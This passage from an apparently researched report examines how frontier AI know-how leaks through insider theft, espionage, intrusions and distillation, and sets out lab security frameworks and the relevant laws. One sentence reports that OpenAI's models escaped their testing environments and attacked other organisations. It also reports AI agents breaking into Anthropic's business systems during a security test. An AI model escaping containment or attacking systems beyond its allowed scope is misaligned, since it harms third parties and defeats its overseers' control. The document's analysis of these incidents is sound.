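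The US sanctioned MiraclePlus even though prosecutors had portrayed the firm at trial as among those Ding deceived. They alleged that he had sent it a video of Google's technology, presented as his own, and a reference from an email account he had set up in a Google executive's name. An investor can still benefit from a theft it doesn't know about, and the sanctions may lead other funds to ask where a founder's technology came from. Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

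Ding is appealing his conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. Prosecutors can also appeal an acquittal of this kind, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the standard is high.

### xAI's suits against Li and OpenAI

Ding wanted to start his own company, but a departing employee can also take files to an established rival. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential material about the technology behind its Grok chatbot after accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that several former employees had taken secrets, including source code related to Grok, when they left to work there.

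Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the OpenAI suit in February 2026 and a revised version on 15 June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), she said xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take xAI's secrets, or that he disclosed any of them in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. She thought it would be "futile" to continue, so she dismissed the case with prejudice, which means xAI cannot file it again.

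Lin's decision was about OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether Li had taken the files. For a secret to help a rival, an employee has to take it, the rival has to receive it, and the rival's engineers have to use it. A company can often find evidence of the first step in its own records. The other two happen inside the rival company, so a suit against the rival can fail for lack of evidence even if the secret did spread. But OpenAI may also have received nothing, and xAI, as a competitor, had an interest in accusing it.

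Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI, over the alleged questioning of job candidates, is only marginally relevant because it concerns the design of a consumer device, which would not help anyone build a frontier model. Ding's files were also about hardware, but that hardware is used to train frontier models. However, the method Apple alleges could work just as well on a researcher who knows a rival's training recipe.

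### Intrusions and a hidden recorder

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times' *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024) reports that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the intruder had taken no customer information and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

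Such a forum may be useful to a rival because engineers tell colleagues things they leave out of papers, such as which experiments failed and which idea is starting to work. A single message naming the right research direction could save a follower months of work. The public doesn't know whether the stolen messages contained anything that valuable.

Secrets can also leak through recorded conversations. On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). A recorder would be a poor way to steal weights, but it could pick up plans, budgets and research results, and checks on file transfers would not detect this.

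In the same month the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said its test had followed research standards.

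Cathedral had a reason to make its agents look capable, and Anthropic had a reason to make the intrusion look small. The internal messages matter most for the spread of know-how. If they included discussions between researchers, the intrusion could have exposed the same kind of information as the OpenAI forum contained, even though the systems were only for business use.

| Incident | What the person reached | What the person apparently did not reach | How it became public |
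|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Designs for AI chips, machines and networks | Weights and training recipes, which are not among the charges | Criminal charges, after an outsider's tip |
| Forum at OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of new technology | Systems for building and storing models | A newspaper report more than a year later |
| Li at xAI, 2025 | Confidential material about Grok, according to xAI | Not established | xAI's lawsuit |
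| Conference room at OpenAI, 2026 | Possibly executives' conversations | Weights, according to OpenAI | An arrest |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Customer details; also salaries and messages, according to Cathedral | Weights, source code and users' conversations, according to Anthropic | Cathedral's own announcement |

### Why known cases can't give a rate

The public learns of a theft only if someone detects it and then someone discloses it. The number of known cases is therefore

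$$\text{known cases} = \text{thefts} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share of those disclosed}$$

Suppose three thefts are publicly known. If victims detect half of all thefts and half of those become public, there were probably about 12 thefts in total. If victims detect only 5% and a fifth of those become public, there were about 300. Nobody knows either share for AI labs, so the known cases can't show which total is more accurate.

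Disclosure of thefts and breaches may be rare. OpenAI kept the forum breach private until people who knew about it spoke to a newspaper. Admitting to a theft may worry a lab's customers and investors and show other thieves where its security is weak. A lab may also prefer to settle privately with a former employee rather than describe its secrets in court.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical, because careful, patient or well-trained insiders are less likely to appear in the public record. Ding described Google's technology on stage and posed as an expert on it to investors across China. If he had quietly joined a large company with the same files, there would have been no talk to report.

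Prosecutors' choices affect the record too. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a country other than China, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The first Trump administration's China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, led to mostly failed prosecutions of American academics of Chinese origin, and the government ended it in 2022. If investigators look harder at one group, they will find more cases there, even if other people steal just as often. A lab that took such a record as proof that its Chinese-born staff were dangerous would wrong innocent people and miss thieves of other backgrounds, and it might lose excellent researchers.

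### Is state espionage already extensive?

Many people in the industry think states are already stealing from frontier labs. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code. He was sure people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the labs protect their secrets so badly that China can easily take them.

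There is a reasonable case for this view. The secrets are valuable, and a state is the thief best able to use them, because it can supply the chips, data centres and engineers. Ding, a mid-level engineer whose theft the judge called feeble, copied files for nearly a year from Google, one of the world's most experienced technology companies. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage, told The Wire China that Google's protection against insiders had been "horrific". A leading state's intelligence service, which RAND places in its most capable class of attacker, should be able to do much better than Ding.

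But this argument is about what states could do, and there is little public evidence that they have done it. The only AI-related economic espionage conviction the FBI official could cite in January no longer stands. As of early December 2026, there is no public case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model.

A state could have done so without the public finding out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it has happened, and a 30% chance that such a theft would have become public by now. The absence of a public case should lower the first estimate only to about 41%:

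$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 0.41$$

Even a strongly suspected theft may never lead to a verdict. In July 2026 the Department of Justice dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and its subsidiaries, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Dropping the case doesn't settle whether the accusation was true.

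The distillation campaigns are better evidence that some Chinese labs did not have stolen weights, at least for the models they were querying. A lab that held Claude's weights could run Claude on its own chips and would have little reason to query it through fraudulent accounts on the scale that Anthropic alleges. An intelligence service could still have stolen the weights and kept them to itself, because each company it shared them with would make discovery more likely.

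Stolen insights are much harder to trace than stolen weights. If a copied model appears in public, its owner may recognise it from a watermark or from the way it answers. A training method leaves no such mark on the models built with it, and another lab can say it found the method independently. Often that will be true, as it was for the *DAPO* team. So a lab keeping a dangerous method secret can't conclude that nobody else has it just because no theft has been reported.

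## Security measures inside the labs

A lab may never find out that someone has taken a training method, so it has to rely mainly on prevention. Prevention is much harder for algorithmic insights than for model weights, because insights are smaller and more people need to know them.

### Why weights are easier to guard

A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. The main idea behind OpenAI's o1 fits in a sentence of less than 200 bytes, under a five-billionth of that size.

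The large size of a model's weights helps a lab protect them. If the lab lets no more than one megabyte a second leave the data centre, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy a terabyte, which gives the lab time to notice. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage imagines someone writing down a trillion weights by hand at one a second, which would take about 32,000 years. By contrast, an idea that fits in one sentence would get out of the data centre in less than a millisecond, and an employee could remember it.

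Few people, even among researchers, need to handle a model's weights directly, so a lab can put the weights behind software that answers questions but never hands over the file. A lab can't hide a training method from its engineers in the same way, because they have to know the method to apply it. RAND (2024) chose to study how to protect weights partly for this reason, noting that an engineer can leave a lab remembering a model's architecture.

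Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore start with measures that protect weights, then add others to protect insights.

### Two security frameworks

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 framework, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The framework defined five classes of attacker and five matching security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used both scales in their July 2026 study of insights. Their 20 experts completed worksheets, and ten of them also met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025. The experts judged which attackers could carry out each kind of attack and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find levels where protection was too weak or too strong, and interviewed eight experts in more depth.

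Most of the 20 people in the group were security specialists. Only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group was better able to judge whether a measure would stop a thief than how much it would slow research.

The study lists 44 kinds of attack in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing access controls, attacks specific to AI, human intelligence, access to data or networks, physical access to systems, and attacks through suppliers. RAND had already listed 38 of the 44 as threats to model weights. Most of the six additions concern what people say, or what others can see and hear. They include surveillance, former employees, and elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation).

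The experts were most concerned about human intelligence, the use of people to obtain secrets. They also thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Anthropic accidentally published internal files in March 2026 because of an ordinary mistake of this kind.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures for insights |
|---|---|---|
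| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Private AI systems for internal tests; software that detects intruders |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it; encrypted devices; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with code names; screening of new staff; no personal devices |
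| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Separate encryption for each compartment; two people to open the most sensitive material; travel limits |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's help | Isolated buildings; government-style clearances; no remote work |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. A lab can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

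The two frameworks already differ at level 2, where a lab keeps weights only on servers, not laptops. It can't easily restrict insights this way, because researchers need them in code, documents and meetings. At level 3, authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. To protect insights, the lab relies mainly on compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each employee only the groups they need.

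Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers probably have most of levels 1 and 2 in place. They compare level 3 to the practice of security-conscious defence contractors and think labs could start on it now. Their assessment is an informed guess rather than an audit, and some evidence about OpenAI counts against it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories. If the five are right, OpenAI had not fully applied even level 2's rule about sharing research only with those who need it.

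Under Level 5, staff could handle the most sensitive insights only in isolated, shielded buildings, and could not discuss them anywhere else. They would need approval for risky travel and might have to live on site. Nobody could work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Only people cleared by a single country would have access, with no routine sharing with foreign nationals. Brundage considers universal clearances unworkable at American labs because so many essential staff are not citizens.

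A lab would need years, and probably government help, to prepare for level 5. Even then, the study says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by leading states.

### How compartments work and what they cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartmentalization with an invented lab. Dr Chen, who chooses training data there, needs to know how the data affects another team's secret training recipe.

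- With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.
- At level 2, the other team's leader sends her a summary of the part she needs.
- At level 3, someone on that team writes a summary that leaves out the actual techniques. The lab's software logs the transfer and alerts security staff because the two teams have never exchanged material before.
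- At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.
- At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. A security officer checks the summary, and two people deliver it on a removable drive.

A simple calculation shows the benefit. Suppose 100 people know a recipe with five parts, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing on everything they know. The chance that the whole recipe gets out is 63%. If the lab splits them into five groups of 20, each knowing one part, the chance that any particular part gets out falls to 18%. The chance that all five do is about 0.02%:

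$$(1-0.99^{20})^5 \approx 0.0002$$

Splitting knowledge among staff works best for a long recipe whose parts are of little use alone. A lab can't split an insight that fits in one sentence, so it can only limit how many people know it.

Compartments also slow research, because fewer people see each problem. If one engineer in 50 would recognise why a training run keeps failing, a group of 100 has an 87% chance of including someone who does, compared with 33% for a group of 20. The person writing the summary for Dr Chen may also leave out a detail without realising she needs it, much as the laser builders Collins studied did.

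AI tools can weaken the barriers between a lab's projects. An assistant that searches all of the lab's code may show an employee material from a project they have no permission to see. The complexity of OpenAI's largest code repository may once have deterred thieves, but AsiaOne notes that AI agents can now search a repository of that size.

### Vetting, monitoring and limits on discussion

Vetting means checking whether an employee is likely to steal secrets or is vulnerable to pressure. At level 3, a lab screens new staff in sensitive roles. At level 4, staff must also disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion. Some security officers recommend checks on finances and social contacts, and even lie-detector tests, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). Such checks delay hiring and may put off excellent researchers who have done nothing wrong. They also miss people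 who become a risk later. Linwei Ding, for example, began copying Google's files about three years after it hired him.

A lab can also require staff to use company computers, ban removable drives and restrict screenshots. Software can learn each person's usual behaviour and flag sudden changes, such as opening far more files than normal. These measures do little to stop someone who memorises an idea. They also reduce staff trust, especially at level 4, where security staff may combine records of travel and building entry with the content of messages. An employee worried about a dangerous model may hesitate to write to a colleague about it if security staff might read the message.

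Limits on discussion most directly protect secrets that people can remember. At level 4, a lab reviews papers and social media posts that might touch on sensitive work, and holds its most sensitive conversations in soundproof rooms. Limiting what staff publish can make recruitment harder, and outsiders learn less about what the lab is building. The whistleblower protections at level 2 could reduce the second problem, but only if staff trust them.

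The experts disagreed about the stricter measures. Those from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states. The experts mostly agreed that some measures were needed for security but would badly disrupt research, and they disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify that disruption.

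### What the labs say they do

OpenAI uses a form of compartmentalization called "information tenting". Before it released o1, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless staff had approval to connect them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that OpenAI strengthened staff vetting. Tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

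Tenting may have kept o1's details secret during development, but it could not protect the existence proof that came with the launch.

In August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, AsiaOne reports. On 2 November OpenAI announced that the security start-up Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to test its defences. Cathedral had announced the month before that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems.

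Both companies are also hiring more people to guard against insiders. Huxiu cites counts by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs:

| Company | Insider-threat openings in 2025 | Openings in 2026, as of November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 22 |

The counts indicate that the companies want more protection but don't measure how much they have. Huxiu also reports that, according to a former US Secret Service agent, both were struggling to fill such jobs. In one advertisement, Anthropic describes itself as one of the targets that most interest state hackers. According to Situational Awareness, Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2024 that its protection of weights was at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, though that rating is now more than two years old.

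Current and former OpenAI staff have questioned how much priority security gets. Two employees warned executives that the company was not doing enough to secure its models during tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. OpenAI's models later escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. No know-how was stolen in these escapes, but the same pressure to move fast affects both containment and protection against theft. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

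OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Moving a quarter of its production engineers suggests that management now accepts at least part of the criticism.

### Should labs protect secrets before weights?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that labs needed to protect algorithmic secrets from states years before they needed the same protection for weights. A rival that stole GPT-4's weights would have a model that soon became outdated, but it could use stolen methods in every later model, and labs were already inventing the methods for much more powerful systems. He thought the secrets could be as valuable as having 10 to 100 times as much compute, and predicted that labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

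He also answered the objection that security would slow American labs too much. A 10% slowdown might hurt one lab in competition with the others, but if every lab accepted it, the United States would keep most of its lead. It would set the labs back about five weeks a year, so by his reasoning it is worthwhile if it leaves foreign followers more than five weeks further behind for each year it lasts. He also thought gradual security improvements would disrupt research less than a sudden government crackdown later.

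Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would become central to the next generation of models, and Chinese labs were using it well within 24 months. But there is no public evidence that they stole the method, and DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, before his essay appeared. Theft may also have helped, but perfect security at American labs would not have stopped DeepSeek's own research, so he probably overestimated how much know-how could be kept from China through secrecy.

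Brundage, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, would make protecting model weights the first priority. He disagrees with what he calls "security doomers", who think that states can steal anything or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worth it. He points out that governments keep nuclear weapons both secure and ready for use, and that companies protect the secret keys behind online commerce while billions of people rely on them.

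For the most capable models, he proposes requiring several people to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre. Equipment at both ends of each cable would let through only expected kinds of data, and well-funded teams would repeatedly try to break in. Governments could help pay for the research, and labs could share their designs, so that no company bore the whole cost. Some of the technology was not ready; chips that protect a model's weights while it runs could not yet handle the largest models.

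One view is that protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome, though some may be worth guarding for a while. No lab could accept a measure that halved its research speed, because its rivals would overtake it.

Whether a lab should protect its weights or its training methods first depends partly on the attacker. A criminal group with enough hardware to run a stolen model can use the weights immediately, but would gain little from a method for training a new one. A state with large data centres could benefit from the method for years. Brundage's priority therefore makes more sense for preventing misuse by small groups, and Aschenbrenner's for slowing a well-resourced state. Aschenbrenner's approach also requires secrets that followers won't soon discover for themselves, because a lab gains little by spending years on a secure building for a technique that others will find in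 six months.

### When secrecy hides danger

Strict secrecy can hide risks from people who might reduce them. In a compartmentalized lab, a safety researcher who wants to know whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people may get only a summary written by the team whose work she is checking. Outside evaluators may see even less.

The public learned of the security complaints at OpenAI because people familiar with them spoke to reporters. Stricter limits on discussion could also have kept those complaints hidden. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over confidential material has raised questions about oversight and independent testing.

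Secrecy can also delay safety work at other labs. A paper describing a test for deception may make sense only if it includes details of how the developer trained the model. If a review delays the paper by six months, other developers go without the test for that long.

Aschenbrenner replies that secrecy can make AI safer by preserving a lead. With a lead of one or two years rather than one or two months, a country could spend an extra six months making a powerful system safe. This argument holds only if the leading labs would use the time for safety, and the pressure to meet release dates at OpenAI gives some reason to doubt that they would.

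A lab can reduce the conflict by guarding fewer things. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, for example, separating insights about particular dangerous capabilities from those that improve AI in general. The lab could then apply the strictest rules to the first kind and share safety research more freely.

It could also let a few safety reviewers see every compartment, so that they could find dangers that appear only when the parts are combined. In the earlier example, adding five reviewers who know the whole recipe, each with the same 1% chance of passing it on, would raise the chance of losing all of it from 0.02% to about 5%, still far below the original 63%.

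## Laws that restrict the spread of know-how

A lab can dismiss an employee who reveals a secret, but it needs a court or a government to stop a rival from using that secret. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws for other purposes, such as settling disputes between companies or keeping weapons technology from enemies, so the laws thoroughly cover some of the ways know-how spreads and barely cover others.

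### Trade-secret law

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The owner has to prove four things:

- the information is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means;
- the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret;
- it relates to a product or service sold, or meant for sale, across state or national borders;
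- the defendant acquired it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or a breach of confidence, or disclosed or used it while having reason to know that it came from such a source.

A secret recipe for pretraining could easily meet the first three conditions. The fourth is harder to prove because the evidence is usually inside the rival company, as xAI found when it sued OpenAI. The Act also treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as proper means. A follower that works out a method on its own, as the *DAPO* team did, may use it even if a frontier lab found it first and kept it secret.

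The Act also doesn't stop researchers from using their general skill in a new job. Courts have long held that this skill belongs to the worker, who can't leave it behind and otherwise couldn't work for anyone else in the field. An engineer's habit of checking whether a model's answers have become too alike is general skill, but the exact data mixture of her old lab's latest model is a trade secret, even if she has it only in her head. Knowledge that an expensive experiment failed can also be a trade secret, but if a rival never runs the experiment, there is no sign that anyone warned it.

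A court can order a company to stop using a secret and pay damages, but it can't forbid someone to take a job merely because of what they know. The Act therefore covers files and specific secrets fairly well, but not the tacit knowledge that makes job changes an important way for know-how to spread.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to knowingly steal a trade secret. For ordinary theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. For economic espionage, they must show a link to a foreign government, which they failed to prove against Linwei Ding. The Act can apply to a foreigner abroad if part of the crime took place in the United States, but prosecutors can do little to a suspect who stays in a country that won't extradite him.

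Sanctions can reach further, as they did with Ding's backers. The law behind them, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, took effect in January 2023 and covers significant thefts that threaten national security or the economy. Unless he grants a waiver, the president must impose at least five of twelve penalties on each foreign company he identifies under the Act. These include freezing the company's American assets and barring Americans from investing in it, but they do little harm to a company with no American investors, suppliers or customers.

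The Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects some whistleblowers. Employees can't be held liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Building a dangerous model may not be illegal, so an employee who reports one can't be sure of this protection.

### Non-competes, paid leave and no-hire pacts

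A non-compete agreement is a promise not to join a rival for some time after leaving a job. California has refused to enforce most such agreements since 1872. A lab in San Francisco can require its staff to keep its secrets, but can't stop them from joining a competitor.

British employers have more power. Senior employees often have notice periods of three to six months, which employers can make them spend at home on full pay (garden leave). Courts will also enforce a non-compete that goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-competes of up to a year while paying them.

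Paid leave mainly protects recipes, which go out of date much faster than an engineer's judgment. It also keeps safety researchers away from their work for as long as it does everyone else.

The United States nearly adopted a rule like California's nationwide. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule banning almost all non-competes, which it estimated covered 30 million workers. A federal judge in Texas overturned the rule that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The law therefore still varies by state. Florida, unlike California, passed a law in 2025 that lets employers hold some highly paid staff to non-competes of up to four years.

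Labs can't get around California's law by agreeing not to hire from one another. In 2010 the Department of Justice accused Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies of making such pacts, and the companies agreed to stop. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a suit by their employees. A safety motive might not excuse a new pact. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public.

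#### Did free movement help Silicon Valley?

The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so engineers there tended to stay with one company. Engineers in California moved often and took know-how with them. Each employer lost some secrets but gained others, and people across the district learned faster.

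Later studies support parts of this account. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006) that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. The rate was similarly high in the state's other computer clusters, which suggests that the law played a part. But Californians in other industries did not change employers more often than their counterparts elsewhere.

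Michigan provides a cleaner test because it began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) compared its inventors with those in states whose law had not changed, and found that Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers. The drop was larger for specialists in narrow technical fields, and many frontier AI researchers are such specialists. Later work by Marx and other colleagues found that the change also led inventors to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce non-competes. A country that made it harder for its AI researchers to change employers might similarly lose some of them to another country.

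These studies show that non-competes reduce movement. It is harder to show that movement explains Silicon Valley's success, since the Valley also had more venture capital and different companies. Non-competes may also benefit innovation. Raffaele Conti (2014) found signs that companies take on riskier research when they can enforce such agreements, presumably because they worry less that staff will take the results to a rival.

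If movement between employers speeds up AI innovation, it does so largely by spreading know-how, including any that makes dangerous models easier to build. A narrow rule, such as a year's paid leave for the few dozen people who know a hazardous method, would delay that method's spread without restricting the whole profession. California would have to change its law to allow such a rule.

### Export controls

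Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or information abroad. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, American law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or people granted asylum.

Deemed-export rules are one of the few legal tools that can restrict conversation inside a lab. But they treat people differently based on citizenship, which is a poor predictor of who will steal. Applying them to frontier training methods would also be very disruptive, because so many essential researchers at American labs are foreign.

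The rules also exempt published information, including papers, public code and talks, as well as most basic research that scientists intend to publish. An engineer who secretly emails a controlled training recipe to a laboratory in Beijing may be committing a crime, but a lab that posts the same recipe publicly has generally broken no export rule.

#### The American position

The United States has come closer to controlling weights than methods. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

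In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered the models Mythos and Fable and came after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. Days earlier, an executive order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. The government can therefore act quickly against one company without publishing a general rule. No published American rule appears to specifically cover the methods for training frontier models, although general restrictions on dealing with blacklisted organisations can apply to them.

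#### China's draft

China now also has know-how it wants to protect. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 40 more technologies whose export it would prohibit or restrict. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI. China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

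The draft covers running a restricted model overseas but does not cover giving foreigners access to it over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Foreign developers could therefore still read DeepSeek's reports, build on Kimi's weights and distil a Chinese model through its public interface, which are the main ways Chinese know-how reaches the rest of the world.

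The rules would mostly affect private transfers, such as a Chinese company teaching a foreign partner how to train a model. Companies already have to register some of these transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

China can also restrict people's movement more directly than the United States can. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because their passports were being held. Such limits reduce recruitment by foreign labs and conversation at conferences. Chinese researchers also learn less from foreign colleagues and have fewer chances to discuss safety with them in person.

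### Laws against distillation

Most labs' terms of service forbid customers to use model outputs to train competing models. These terms are a contract, so they bind only the people who accept them. A lab can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms, but it is much less likely to win damages from a developer in China that bought access through several resellers.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that intellectual property law adds little protection against distillation. Copyright protects a model's code, but distillation doesn't copy the code. Text that a model writes without enough human involvement has no author and so no copyright. Patents don't help much either, because a student model can learn from the original model's answers without using a patented method.

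A trade-secret claim is hard to make because any customer can see a model's answers. The most helpful precedent for the labs is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court let an insurance-software company pursue a claim against rivals accused of collecting much of its database by requesting quotes in bulk. But that case involved a private database and allegations of copied code.

Sokhansanj wrote in July that the argument would be different if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. In September, Anthropic alleged that one lab had sometimes obtained it. If Anthropic can prove this, its claim against that lab would be stronger than the general argument suggests. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes that there is still no clear precedent on whether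 distilling a competitor's model infringes the competitor's intellectual property.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, America's main law against hacking, may be more useful. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't break the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose, so breaking a lab's terms generally doesn't violate it. But a distiller that returns under a false identity after the lab has shut it out may be breaking the Act, though the offense would be using the fake accounts rather than the training itself.

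#### The White House memorandum and the bill in Congress

In NSTM-4, a memorandum released on 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The memorandum imposed no penalties. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government promised to share information with American labs, help them develop defences and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible.

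The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would go further. As introduced on 15 April, the bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign developers have carried out "model extraction attacks" and who has sold them fraudulent accounts. The State Department would then publish the attackers' names. Officials would have to consider adding later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may send to them, and the president could freeze their American assets.

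The bill's definition of an attack covers three kinds of unauthorised querying to build or improve another model:

- getting around technical controls, identity checks or limits on where people may use the model;
- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breaking terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs for this purpose.

The last of these would give private companies a lot of power, because each lab writes its own terms. Any foreign developer, not just a Chinese or Russian one, could be put on a government blacklist for breaking those terms, even with a genuine account. An American developer would not be blacklisted for the same thing, although the practice is common in the United States. Sokhansanj notes that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

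The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that carrying it out would cost about $35 million by 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill was apparently not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). In October, lawmakers from both parties proposed a separate bill to develop federal guidance on distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

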